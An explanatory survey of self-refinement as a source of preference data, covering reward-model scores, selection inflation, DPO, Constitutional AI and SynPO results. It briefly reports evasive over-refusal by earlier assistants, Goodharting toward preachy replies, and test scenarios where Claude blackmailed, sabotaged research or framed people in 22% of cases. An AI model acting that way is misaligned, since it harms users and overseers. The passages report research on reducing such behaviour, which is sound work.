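# Does self-refinement improve preference data? Reward-model scores, response quality and the risk of drift

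## How refined answers become preference data, and what a score can show

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to write by predicting text, and developers then train them further to give answers that suit the people who ask. Much of this later training uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt (a question or an instruction), two answers and a label for the better one. The training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also produce comparisons automatically. One way is self-refinement, in which a model rewrites its own answer and the rewrite goes into the data as the better one.

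The label is right only if the rewrite is better than the answer it replaced. The usual evidence is a score from a reward model, a second model trained on human or machine judgements of which answers are better. But reward models make mistakes, and a rewrite can score higher because of those mistakes (for being longer, say) without being any better. The scores may also be high only because someone selected the high-scoring answers, not because of the rewriting.

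### From a rewrite to a preference pair

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example. A user tells a chatbot that they are interested in playing table tennis. The chatbot replies that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The rewritten reply calls table tennis a fun sport that takes quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before or wants to learn. The prompt and the two replies become a preference pair when the rewrite is labelled "chosen" and the original "rejected". The rewriting step does not supply these labels, so a person, a program or a fixed rule has to assign them.

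In *Self-Refine*, a single model writes an answer, criticises it (here, for giving no information about the game and showing little understanding of the user), then rewrites it using the criticism. The model that rewrites is the refiner, and each rewrite is a refinement round. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds and kept the earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change during these rounds. A training iteration, by contrast, consists of generating a batch of pairs and then changing the weights.

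To decide which answer wins, many pipelines use a reward model. This is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The standard link between such numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

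where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To train the reward model, developers take labelled pairs and adjust the weights to make $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ small on average, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's.

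The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 3 on the table-tennis prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a question about tax. To compare reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero. Some pipelines replace the reward model with a judge, a language model prompted to rate answers or pick the better of two. Its ratings and verdicts count as scores too.

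### What training does with the pair

Older pipelines fitted a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs directly. For each answer $y$ it uses the ratio $R(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The top is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and the bottom is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before training, so $R(y)$ shows how many times likelier training has made that answer. DPO then minimises

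$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{R(y_w)}{R(y_l)}\right)\right].$$ The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to that copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. At the start the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the table-tennis rewrite ten times as probable as it was and the original reply a tenth as probable. The loss on that pair is then about 0.49.

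Each step of training raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The reward model's scores appear nowhere in the loss. If a reward model picked the winner, only its verdict survives, and a rewrite that won by a hair starts with the same weight as one that won by a mile. (The loss is also purely relative. It can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, so long as the rejected one falls further.)

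There is a decent theoretical reason to include rewrites in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO has no direct signal to make an excellent answer more probable if that answer never appears in a comparison. A refiner could add some of these missing answers if it reaches ones the model seldom produces in a single attempt, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### Scoring higher, being better, training better

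If a developer reports that a refined dataset scores well, a reader could take this to mean that the refined answers score higher than the originals, that they are better, or that a model trained on them will give better answers. In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false, and each needs different evidence.

Showing that refined answers score higher only requires running the same scorer on answers to the same prompts before and after refinement. This is inexpensive and involves no people.

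Showing that refined answers are better requires a check outside the scorer, either people who compare the versions without knowing which is which or tasks with known correct answers. Madaan and colleagues used both kinds of check, with different results. On dialogue replies written by GPT-4, preference judgements favoured the refined version by 74.6 to 25.4. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% correct, and the older GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The problem was the criticism step. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. For some comparisons, they also used GPT-4 in place of human raters, and reported correlations with human preference of 82% on one task, 71% on dialogue and 68% on inventing acronyms. GPT-4's judgements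 are informative about quality, but it is still a scorer, so they belong with the evidence on scores.

The claim about training needs a trained model, and preferably two that differ only in their data: one trained on refined pairs and one on pairs made from unrefined answers at similar cost. Good scores on the data are no substitute. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had models answer each prompt between 5 and 200 times, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained on the pairs with DPO. More samples meant higher-scoring chosen answers and wider gaps. The trained models did not improve steadily, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, got worse. It did better when the rejected answer sat about two standard deviations below the prompt's average score, with the chosen answer two above. That recipe won 48.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval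 2, a set of 805 test questions, after a correction for answer length, about three points more than the highest-against-lowest recipe. Very narrow gaps were bad as well: pairing an answer two deviations above average with one a single deviation above gave 34.63%. (AlpacaEval is itself an automatic evaluation, so even this is a score on the trained model's answers.)

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) offer an explanation that may also apply to DPO, although they analyse how reward models learn. Picking the best of a larger batch widens the margin in each pair, but it also concentrates the chosen answers at the top of the range. The data therefore contains few comparisons between middling answers, and the learner has less information to relate one part of the range to another. They note that researchers often identify "better" preference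 data by its reward-model scores, and that a higher-scoring answer need not make a more informative pair.

### Four measures and what they leave out

Distribution shift here means a change in the overall spread of answers, and therefore of their scores, between the originals and the rewrites. The full spread is too much to take in at once, so researchers summarise it.

The most common summary is the **mean score per refinement round**, which is the average score of all the original answers, then of all the first rewrites, and so on. Madaan and colleagues report these averages for three tasks, using a task-specific measure for each and pooling the results from three models.

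| Task | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing a sentence that includes many given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

For code, most of the gain arrives in the first round. But an average doesn't show which answers improved. A rise of one point could mean that every answer improved by one point, or that a tenth of them improved by twenty while the rest fell by a little over one, and the refiner would be doing quite different things in each case.

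A **full score histogram** for each round shows this kind of unevenness, including whether the weak answers disappeared, the best ones improved, or the spread narrowed. It doesn't show which rewrite came from which answer, so if half the answers gain two points and the other half lose two, the histograms before and after can look almost the same. Plotting the score change for each prompt shows these gains and losses, and it also removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model may add to each prompt's scores.

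The **chosen-minus-rejected gap** is $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$, averaged over pairs or plotted as its own histogram. The arbitrary constants cancel here too. However, the gap widens both when the chosen answer improves and when the rejected one gets worse, so a dataset with very bad rejected answers can have a large gap even if its chosen answers are mediocre.

The last measure is the **share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher**. It treats a win by 0.01 and a win by 10 alike, and it depends heavily on the scorer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) rescored five openly available DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth contained only programming tasks and was more consistent, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. Djuhera and colleagues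 suggest that some of the original choices were arbitrary or fell between near-identical answers. That is plausible, but two imperfect scorers will also disagree about some correctly labelled pairs, so the remaining 20–30% is not the proportion of bad labels.

That study distinguishes two roles for a scorer. The selector determines which answers enter the dataset and which of them counts as chosen. The evaluator measures the finished dataset, or the model trained on it. When one reward model does both jobs, the chosen answer scores higher in 100% of pairs, ties aside, so that percentage is uninformative.

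### Splitting a score into quality and error

Take any answer and write its score as

$$s = q + e,$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, put on the same scale as the score, and $e$ is whatever remains. Quality here means how good the answer is by the standard the score stands in for, such as careful human judgement or a known correct answer. So far this is bookkeeping, and it holds for any scorer. Now average over all the answers before refinement, do the same afterwards, and subtract:

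$$\Delta \bar s = \Delta \bar q + \Delta \bar e.$$

The change in the mean score is the change in quality plus the change in scoring error. If the mean score rises by 0.6 and quality rises by 0.2 according to careful human ratings, the remaining 0.4 is error that refinement added.

Many scoring errors are harmless for this purpose. A scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount still measures a shift correctly, because its error does not change. Random error mostly averages out over thousands of answers, provided nobody has filtered them by score. Errors do damage when refinement changes them. Gao and colleagues describe how this could happen with length. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length even past the point where it helps. They had seen models trained against a reward model write very long answers where people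 would have preferred short ones. A refiner that adds a paragraph each round would then push $\bar e$ up each round, and we couldn't tell this from improvement by the scores alone. The table-tennis rewrite is much longer than the original and also reads as a better reply, so its score would mix the two effects.

A scorer's accuracy on test pairs, say 80%, only partly indicates how much of a rise in its scores reflects better answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in their training data. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and optimised answers against the others. More accurate reward models generally led to better results, but models of similar accuracy led to quite different ones.

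### The best and worst of four

Random scoring errors average out across unfiltered answers, but not across answers kept for their high scores, because a high score partly reflects lucky error. A small calculation shows how large the effect can be.

This illustration uses made-up distributions but a real procedure. *IPO* (2025) describes a pipeline that draws four answers from one model and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest. In the illustration, a model answers each prompt four times, and the selector marks the highest scorer chosen and the lowest rejected. Nobody rewrites the answers, which all come from one unchanged distribution. Quality and error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bell shape is plausible because Xiao and colleagues found roughly normal scores when they plotted 400 answers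 to each of two prompts.

1. The variance of the score is the sum of the two variances, $1+1=2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\approx1.414$.
2. Among four independent draws from a standard normal, the highest lies on average 1.029 above the mean and the lowest 1.029 below it, a distance of about 2.059.
3. Scores are more spread out by a factor of 1.414, so the expected gap in score is $2.059\times1.414\approx2.91$.
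4. Gao and colleagues give the rule for the last step. With normal quality and independent normal error, both averaging zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

The variances are equal here, so the fraction is one half, and the expected gap in quality is about 1.46. The other 1.46 is random scoring error, which raised the scores of the chosen answers and lowered those of the rejected ones. With 200 answers per prompt instead of four, the score gap would be about 7.8, and half of it would still be error.

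The quality gap of 1.46 is real. The chosen answer in these pairs does tend to be better than the rejected one, which is why the method is popular and why DPO can learn from the pairs. But no answer has been improved, even though someone who saw only the finished dataset, with its chosen answers far above its rejected ones, could easily conclude that a refiner had improved them.

A different evaluator would remove some of the inflation, but less of it the more closely its errors match the selector's. If the two sets of errors are the same size and have correlation $\rho$, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, the expected gap in the evaluator's scores is $1.46\times(1+\rho)$.

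| What measures the pairs | Expected gap | Share with chosen answer ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The selector itself | 2.91 | 100% |
| An evaluator whose errors correlate 0.5 with the selector's | 2.18 | 91% |
| An evaluator with independent errors | 1.46 | 79% |
| Quality itself | 1.46 | 89% |

An independent evaluator measures the average gap correctly but understates the share of correctly ordered pairs, because its own errors reverse some of them. Its figure of 79% falls within the range that Djuhera and colleagues found in real datasets. The match is limited evidence because those datasets came from various procedures, but it shows that figures between 70% and 80% are compatible with labels that are mostly right.

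Independent reward models are also hard to find. Gao and colleagues warn that real reward models may be substantially correlated, so a second model that agrees with the first may simply share its biases. The illustration is optimistic too, because it assumes independent normal errors, under which expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. Hard optimisation against a real reward model can instead lead to overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a higher score accompanying lower quality.

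In this example, the gap would be 1.46 even with a perfect evaluator, and refinement would have contributed none of it. A gap measured after selection therefore cannot show that refinement shifted the scores. Showing a shift requires scoring all the originals, all the first rewrites and all the second rewrites on the same prompts, before any selection. In the example, a second unselected batch would have the same expected mean and spread as the first, so the supposed shift would disappear. Pairing answers by position has a similar advantage because it ignores their scores. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ARIES*, a system also known as EVOLVE, with a rule that always marks the last rewrite chosen and the original rejected. The gap then equals the change in mean score between those rounds.

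A fair test also compares the refined answer with as many unrefined answers as the refiner had attempts. Madaan and colleagues ran a version of this test, comparing ChatGPT's refined output with four separate unrefined answers from ChatGPT. Human raters still preferred the refined output to all four, so picking the best of the four would not have matched it, at least for that model on the tasks they tried.

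## Constitutional AI: scoring successive revisions of harmful answers

In *Constitutional AI*, published the year before *Self-Refine*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model rewrite its own answers four times and scored every version. They wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without anyone labelling answers as harmful. Their previous assistant, trained on such labels, often met sensitive questions with a stock reply like "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had favoured evasive replies. The new method replaced those labels with a "constitution", a short list of written principles.

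### The critique-and-revision loop

The loop starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it complied with most requests. The prompts came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack.

The program then draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of two instructions. One asks the model to criticise its last answer, for instance by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The other instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new answer advises strongly against the hack and mentions the legal trouble it could bring. This revision has the same form as the original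 answer, so the program can put it through the loop again with a freshly drawn principle. (The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, and the team added worked examples to the prompt to stop this.)

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of revision on each of 182,831 red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had no training as an assistant, on the revisions from all four rounds. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts.

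This supervised stage used no preference pairs. It discarded the harmful original answers and fine-tuned the model on the revisions. Pairs came in only at a later stage, when the fine-tuned model answered each red-team prompt twice and an AI judge chose the less harmful answer according to a randomly drawn principle. These choices, together with human comparisons on helpfulness, formed the training data for a new reward model, which was then used to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. No pair compared a revision with the answer it replaced, so the later stage provides evidence about AI-made labels, and evidence about rewriting has to come from the supervised stage.

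### Harmlessness up, helpfulness down

Bai and colleagues scored the first answers and all four revisions with three reward models, which they call preference models. One was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, another on human comparisons of helpfulness, and the third on both sets. None was trained on AI-generated labels. The team kept every revision regardless of its score, so selection did not inflate the averages.

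The average harmlessness score rose with every revision, and so did the combined score. The helpfulness score fell.

Some of that fall in the helpfulness score is intended. The workers who labelled helpfulness chose the answer that helped the user more, and the name of a hacking app helps a would-be hacker more than a warning does. But the score would also fall if the revisions had removed useful, harmless material along with the harmful, and the average can't separate the two effects. The combined score can't separate them either, because its trade-off depends on the mix of comparisons in its training data, and nobody decided how much help was worth giving up for a given reduction in harm. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) requires an "alignment score" to rise from answer to revision for the method to succeed. On these curves, the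 revisions meet that condition only if the score measures harmlessness rather than helpfulness.

One conversation in the paper's appendix illustrates what the later rounds added. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model answers with practical tips, such as going when the store is busy and taking small items. In the first revision, the model calls theft unethical and illegal and suggests assistance programmes and food banks. In its next critique, it calls this answer perfect, and the second revision barely changes it. The third adds "Please do not commit a crime." The principle drawn for the fourth round seems to concern suitability for young children, though nobody in the conversation had mentioned a child. The model objects that talk of illegality might be too intense for them, and the fourth revision doesn't mention the law.

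When Bai and colleagues read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later revisions helped only sometimes. The average harmlessness score still kept rising with later revisions.

They also found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, so they tested whether the model needed them by asking for a revision directly. With small models, criticising first led to higher harmlessness scores. With large models, the critiqued revisions scored only slightly higher. The team kept the critiques mainly because they give some view of the model's reasoning. In *Self-Refine*, uninformative criticism had stalled progress on mathematics, and the difference is probably due to the task. The model can work out most of what to fix from "remove any harmful content", but when asked to "correct any mistakes" it still has to find the mistake.

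The number of principles made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness score either. Bai and colleagues still favoured a larger set because they expected it to produce more varied revisions and help exploration during reinforcement learning. The evidence for this is thin. They report in a figure caption that variety increased, but acknowledge in the main text that they had not studied it quantitatively. An average score would be a poor measure of variety, since a model that repeated one stock refusal could score as well as one that varied its replies.

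### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Bai and colleagues warn that reward-model scores become less calibrated at higher values, so readers should take their curves "with a grain of salt". A reward model is calibrated if its score differences correctly predict how often people prefer one answer to another. A one-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, that corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points, and the other 0.6 is scoring error.

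The warning is based on an earlier paper from the same group, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models were well calibrated across ordinary test pairs. But among pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the researchers raised the threshold. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contains few of them, and that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. A calibrated scorer should be wrong more often on close calls, so the last explanation doesn't imply a defect, but the shortage of data is more worrying. Another warning sign appeared when they trained an assistant against one reward model and checked it with a second built from separate comparisons. The two gave similar scores early in training, but then the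 second began giving lower ones.

Refined answers fall in the range where comparisons are scarce, and the way Anthropic collected its harmlessness data made them scarcer. Workers tried to bait the model, and at each turn they picked the *more* harmful of two answers, from which the conversation continued. The data therefore contains many examples of bad replies but, after the first turn, hardly any of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* notes that the data gave no guidance on the upper end of the distribution, which is where a revision that explains why theft is wrong and points to a food bank belongs. A reward model trained on such data can probably tell that revision from a list of shoplifting tips, but it has much less evidence for ranking the third revision against the fourth.

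The first step of the harmlessness curve is therefore more trustworthy than the later ones, and it is also the one the team's own reading of samples supports.

Errors at the top of the score range may also lean in one direction. In a test from the earlier paper, reward models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of how American presidential elections work to an honest admission of not knowing. Anthropic's researchers wrote both replies by hand, so the pair was unlike the model-written answers in the training data. Still, if a refiner made answers smoother without making them more accurate, the same weakness would raise their scores.

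As a remedy, Bai, Jones and colleagues proposed collecting new human comparisons on the high-scoring answers. They had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest assistants, retrained the reward models on those choices and repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. In a controlled test, they trained two assistants on equal amounts of comparison data. One dataset came entirely from the earliest models, and the other was an even mix that included answers from the stronger ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mix. The equivalent for refinement would be to ask people to compare third revisions with fourth ones.

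### What people preferred

The human comparisons in *Constitutional AI* were between finished models, not between successive revisions of an answer. At each turn of a conversation, two models replied and a crowdworker chose the better reply. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, then converted them into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

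The model trained to imitate the revisions was more harmless but less helpful than the helpful-only model, and both differences match the direction of the reward-model scores. The match on helpfulness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the helpful-only model had also been trained with reinforcement learning and the imitator had not. An assistant trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness was more harmless than the imitator. The assistant from the later stage, trained with AI-generated harmlessness labels, was more harmless than all three.

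For these tests, Bai and colleagues changed the standard by telling workers to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. The human comparisons used to train the reward models predated this instruction, and the team thinks those models probably rewarded evasion as a result. Workers' harmlessness ratings of the assistant trained on the older human labels fell late in its training, and the team suspects that it had become steadily more evasive. A reward model trained entirely on human judgements can therefore become a poor measure of quality when people change what they want. This may matter little for the revision curves, since the team found few evasive answers among the revisions, but they read samples rather than counting evasive answers.

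Too much training in the later stage could also make assistants harsh with users or lead them to add the same reassurance to most replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one rejected the idea, explained the damage racism does and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A judge that compares one pair of replies at a time might reasonably favour the warmer one, and it cannot detect that the same warmth appears in thousands of others.

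Several adjustments seemed to help. The team reworded principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and used many principles so that no single one dominated the labels. They also limited how confident the labels could be. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it tended to assign one answer a nearly 100% probability of being better and the other nearly 0%, and assistants trained on those labels drifted towards extreme replies. Restricting every label to between 40% and 60% worked better.

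### Constitution-guided rewriting in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of short principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Claude uses this document to write training conversations, produce answers and rank alternatives. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, warn that a narrow rule can teach a model more than was intended. In their example, a model taught always to recommend professional help when a user brings up emotional topics might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Some of Anthropic's assistants from 2022 had a very similar fault, suggesting therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

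*Statutory AI* (2026) keeps the 2022 loop of critique and revision but replaces the principles with articles of a penal code, hand-picked for each category of harm. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage before fine-tuning, in which they train a model on synthetic documents that discuss its intended behaviour. Depending on the documents, two models that then go through identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, so training on the same revised answers may affect models differently.

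The best recent evidence that rewriting improves training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The team built a dataset of conversations in which users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts a reply, and a fresh copy of Claude reads the exchange with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit it better. After fine-tuning on the rewritten replies, the rate of misbehaviour was about 1%. With the same pipeline but no rewriting step, it was 19%.

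That comparison changes one step in making the data and measures the trained model's behavior, so it doesn't depend on how a reward model scores the rewrites. It doesn't show whether choosing the best of several drafts would have worked as well as rewriting one.

A separate experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that filtering alone has limited effect. They generated scenarios much like the test ones, collected Claude's answers and kept only those in which a judge found no misbehaviour. Training on these answers reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that Claude wrote with an added instruction to weigh its values, also filtered for good behaviour, reduced it to about 3%. The team also tried filtering by reward-model score, but this worked less well than using the judge. They attributed the difference to the reward model being poorly calibrated about how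 an assistant should behave in such situations.

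## SynPO and SGPO: teaching a refiner to approach reference answers

Anthropic's refiners worked from written principles. SynPO (2024) and SGPO (2025) instead use reference answers, which are a stronger source's answers to some prompts, to teach the refiner what a rewrite should look like. The refiner then rewrites the model's answers to other prompts. Unlike *Constitutional AI*, both methods use these rewrites directly as the chosen answers in preference pairs.

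### How SynPO makes its pairs

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, applied SynPO to two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, both with basic chat training. They drew 18,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 instructions, and had GPT-4 Turbo write the reference answers. Each training iteration has five steps.

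1. A fine-tuned copy of the model writes 50,000 new prompts. For each one it receives three keywords from a paragraph of web text and composes a question around them.
2. The current model answers the 18,000 seed prompts. Another copy of the initial model learns to turn each of these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same prompt. This copy is the refiner.
3. The current model answers the new prompts and the refiner rewrites its answers. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer comes from the *initial* model.
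4. A scorer compares the two, and the pair survives only if the rewrite leads by a set margin. Dong and colleagues add 10,000 surviving pairs to those from earlier iterations.
5. Training starts again from the initial model, on all the pairs so far. It uses SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no frozen copy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

From the second iteration on, the refiner rewrites a different answer from the rejected one. In the fourth iteration, the chosen answer comes from a model trained for three iterations and is then rewritten, while the rejected answer comes from a model without that training and isn't rewritten. The gap between them therefore reflects both training and refinement, so a large gap doesn't show that the refiner improved the answer much.

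### Two definitions of "better"

The refiner's training maximises

$$\sum_i \log R(y_i^{*}\mid x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a seed prompt, $y_i$ is the current model's answer, $y_i^{*}$ is GPT-4 Turbo's answer and $R$ is the probability that the refiner gives to it. "Better" here means "more like what GPT-4 Turbo wrote". If GPT-4 Turbo made a mistake or went on too long, the refiner learns that too. (Its prompt does ask it to correct errors and add detail, but the training target is the same whatever the prompt asks for.)

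GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the references without access to the weaker model's answers, so they are not edits of those answers. A refiner could do well on this objective by ignoring the draft and writing what GPT-4 Turbo would have written. Dong and colleagues accept that their refiner will inevitably paraphrase. SynPO may therefore be mostly an indirect way of imitating a stronger model.

SynPO reports results for training Llama3 on the 18,000 references without a refiner. Fine-tuning directly on them raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.4% to 20.1%. Another round of training, with the references as chosen answers and the fine-tuned model's own answers as rejected ones, raised it to 24.6%. Four iterations of SynPO reached 32.1%. Imitating the references therefore accounts for more than half of the gain. Only the remainder could be evidence for refinement, and some of it may come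 from SynPO's much larger supply of prompts.

The filter in step 4 adds a second definition, based on the scorer's ratings. For Mistral the scorer was PairRM, a comparison model with only 0.4 billion parameters. For Llama3 it was ArmoRM, which Dong and colleagues describe as Llama3 itself, although it is a separate reward model built on Llama 3. The filter discards a rewrite that closely resembles GPT-4 Turbo's work if the scorer rates it too low, and keeps one that the scorer overrates. Selection of this kind inflates gaps, as the best-and-worst-of-four example showed. Dong and colleagues also use the scorer to choose the refiner's training data, keeping only seed prompts where the reference outscores the current model's answer by the same margin, so the scorer's errors enter the pipeline twice.

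### Results over four iterations

Dong and colleagues compared SynPO with two other ways of making preference pairs. In sampling-and-ranking, the model answers each prompt five times, and the answers that the same scorer rates highest and lowest form the pair. In Self-Rewarding, the model rates its own answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder queries, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on both.

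| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama3, AlpacaEval | Llama3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 6.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Sampling-and-ranking, iteration 4 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| Self-Rewarding, iteration 4 | 26.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| SynPO, iteration 1 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| SynPO, iteration 2 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| SynPO, iteration 3 | 31.7 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
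| SynPO, iteration 4 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 31.4 |

SynPO easily beats sampling-and-ranking, but the comparison favors SynPO because the sampling-and-ranking models never train on anything derived from GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Self-Rewarding is a fairer comparison because it starts from the same 18,000 references, plus 16,000 GPT-4 Turbo examples of how to judge. After one iteration with Llama3, it scored 20.1%, the same as fine-tuning on the references alone. SynPO overtook it on AlpacaEval in the second iteration and finished seven to eight points ahead.

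Llama3's gain between the first and second iterations probably came more from doubling the data than from a better refiner. In a separate test, a single iteration of SynPO on 20,000 prompts brought Llama3 to 24.3%. In the main experiment, Llama3 needed two iterations and 20,000 accumulated pairs to reach 23.4%.

On Arena-Hard, both models fell by about one point from the third iteration to the fourth. With 500 questions, a win rate can move by about two points by chance, so neither fall means much on its own. But three of the four averages on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, fell at the same step. The most likely explanation is that most of the improvement was over by the third iteration. AlpacaEval scores kept rising, by 2.3 points for Mistral and 3.5 for Llama3, so anyone tracking only that benchmark would have missed the plateau.

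Dong and colleagues also report gains on six tests with known answers, averaging 3.2 points for Mistral and 5.0 for Llama3. Much of this comes from TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Its gains of 16 and 18 points contribute 2.6 and 3.1 points to those averages. UltraFeedback, the source of the seed prompts, takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. For the conference version of the paper, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for shared 13-word sequences and found them in only about 0.1% of TruthfulQA's questions. However, the same search found only 0.1% for UltraFeedback as a whole, which is known to contain TruthfulQA questions, so it probably misses short ones. They credit the gain partly to SimPO, which also improved TruthfulQA results in earlier work. That may well be right, but the search isn't strong enough to rule out that test questions leaked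 into the training prompts.

### A weaker result from a second team

In *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) reran SynPO as a baseline for their system, EVOLVE. They also ran a version of sampling-and-ranking with four answers per prompt, and the order of the two methods reversed.

| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard | MATH |
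|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 17.9 | 16.5 | 35.1 |
| SynPO, iteration 1 | 23.5 | 21.6 | 38.0 |
| SynPO, iteration 2 | 23.1 | 19.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling-and-ranking, iteration 1 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 36.6 |
| Sampling-and-ranking, iteration 2 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 36.7 |

SynPO did about as well as SGPO for one iteration and then stopped improving. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems with known answers, its final score was lower than its starting score. The two teams' set-ups differed in several ways.

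| | Dong and colleagues (Llama3) | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Chat training only | Chat training, then DPO |
| References | 18,000 answers by GPT-4 Turbo | 10,000 preferred answers from UltraFeedback |
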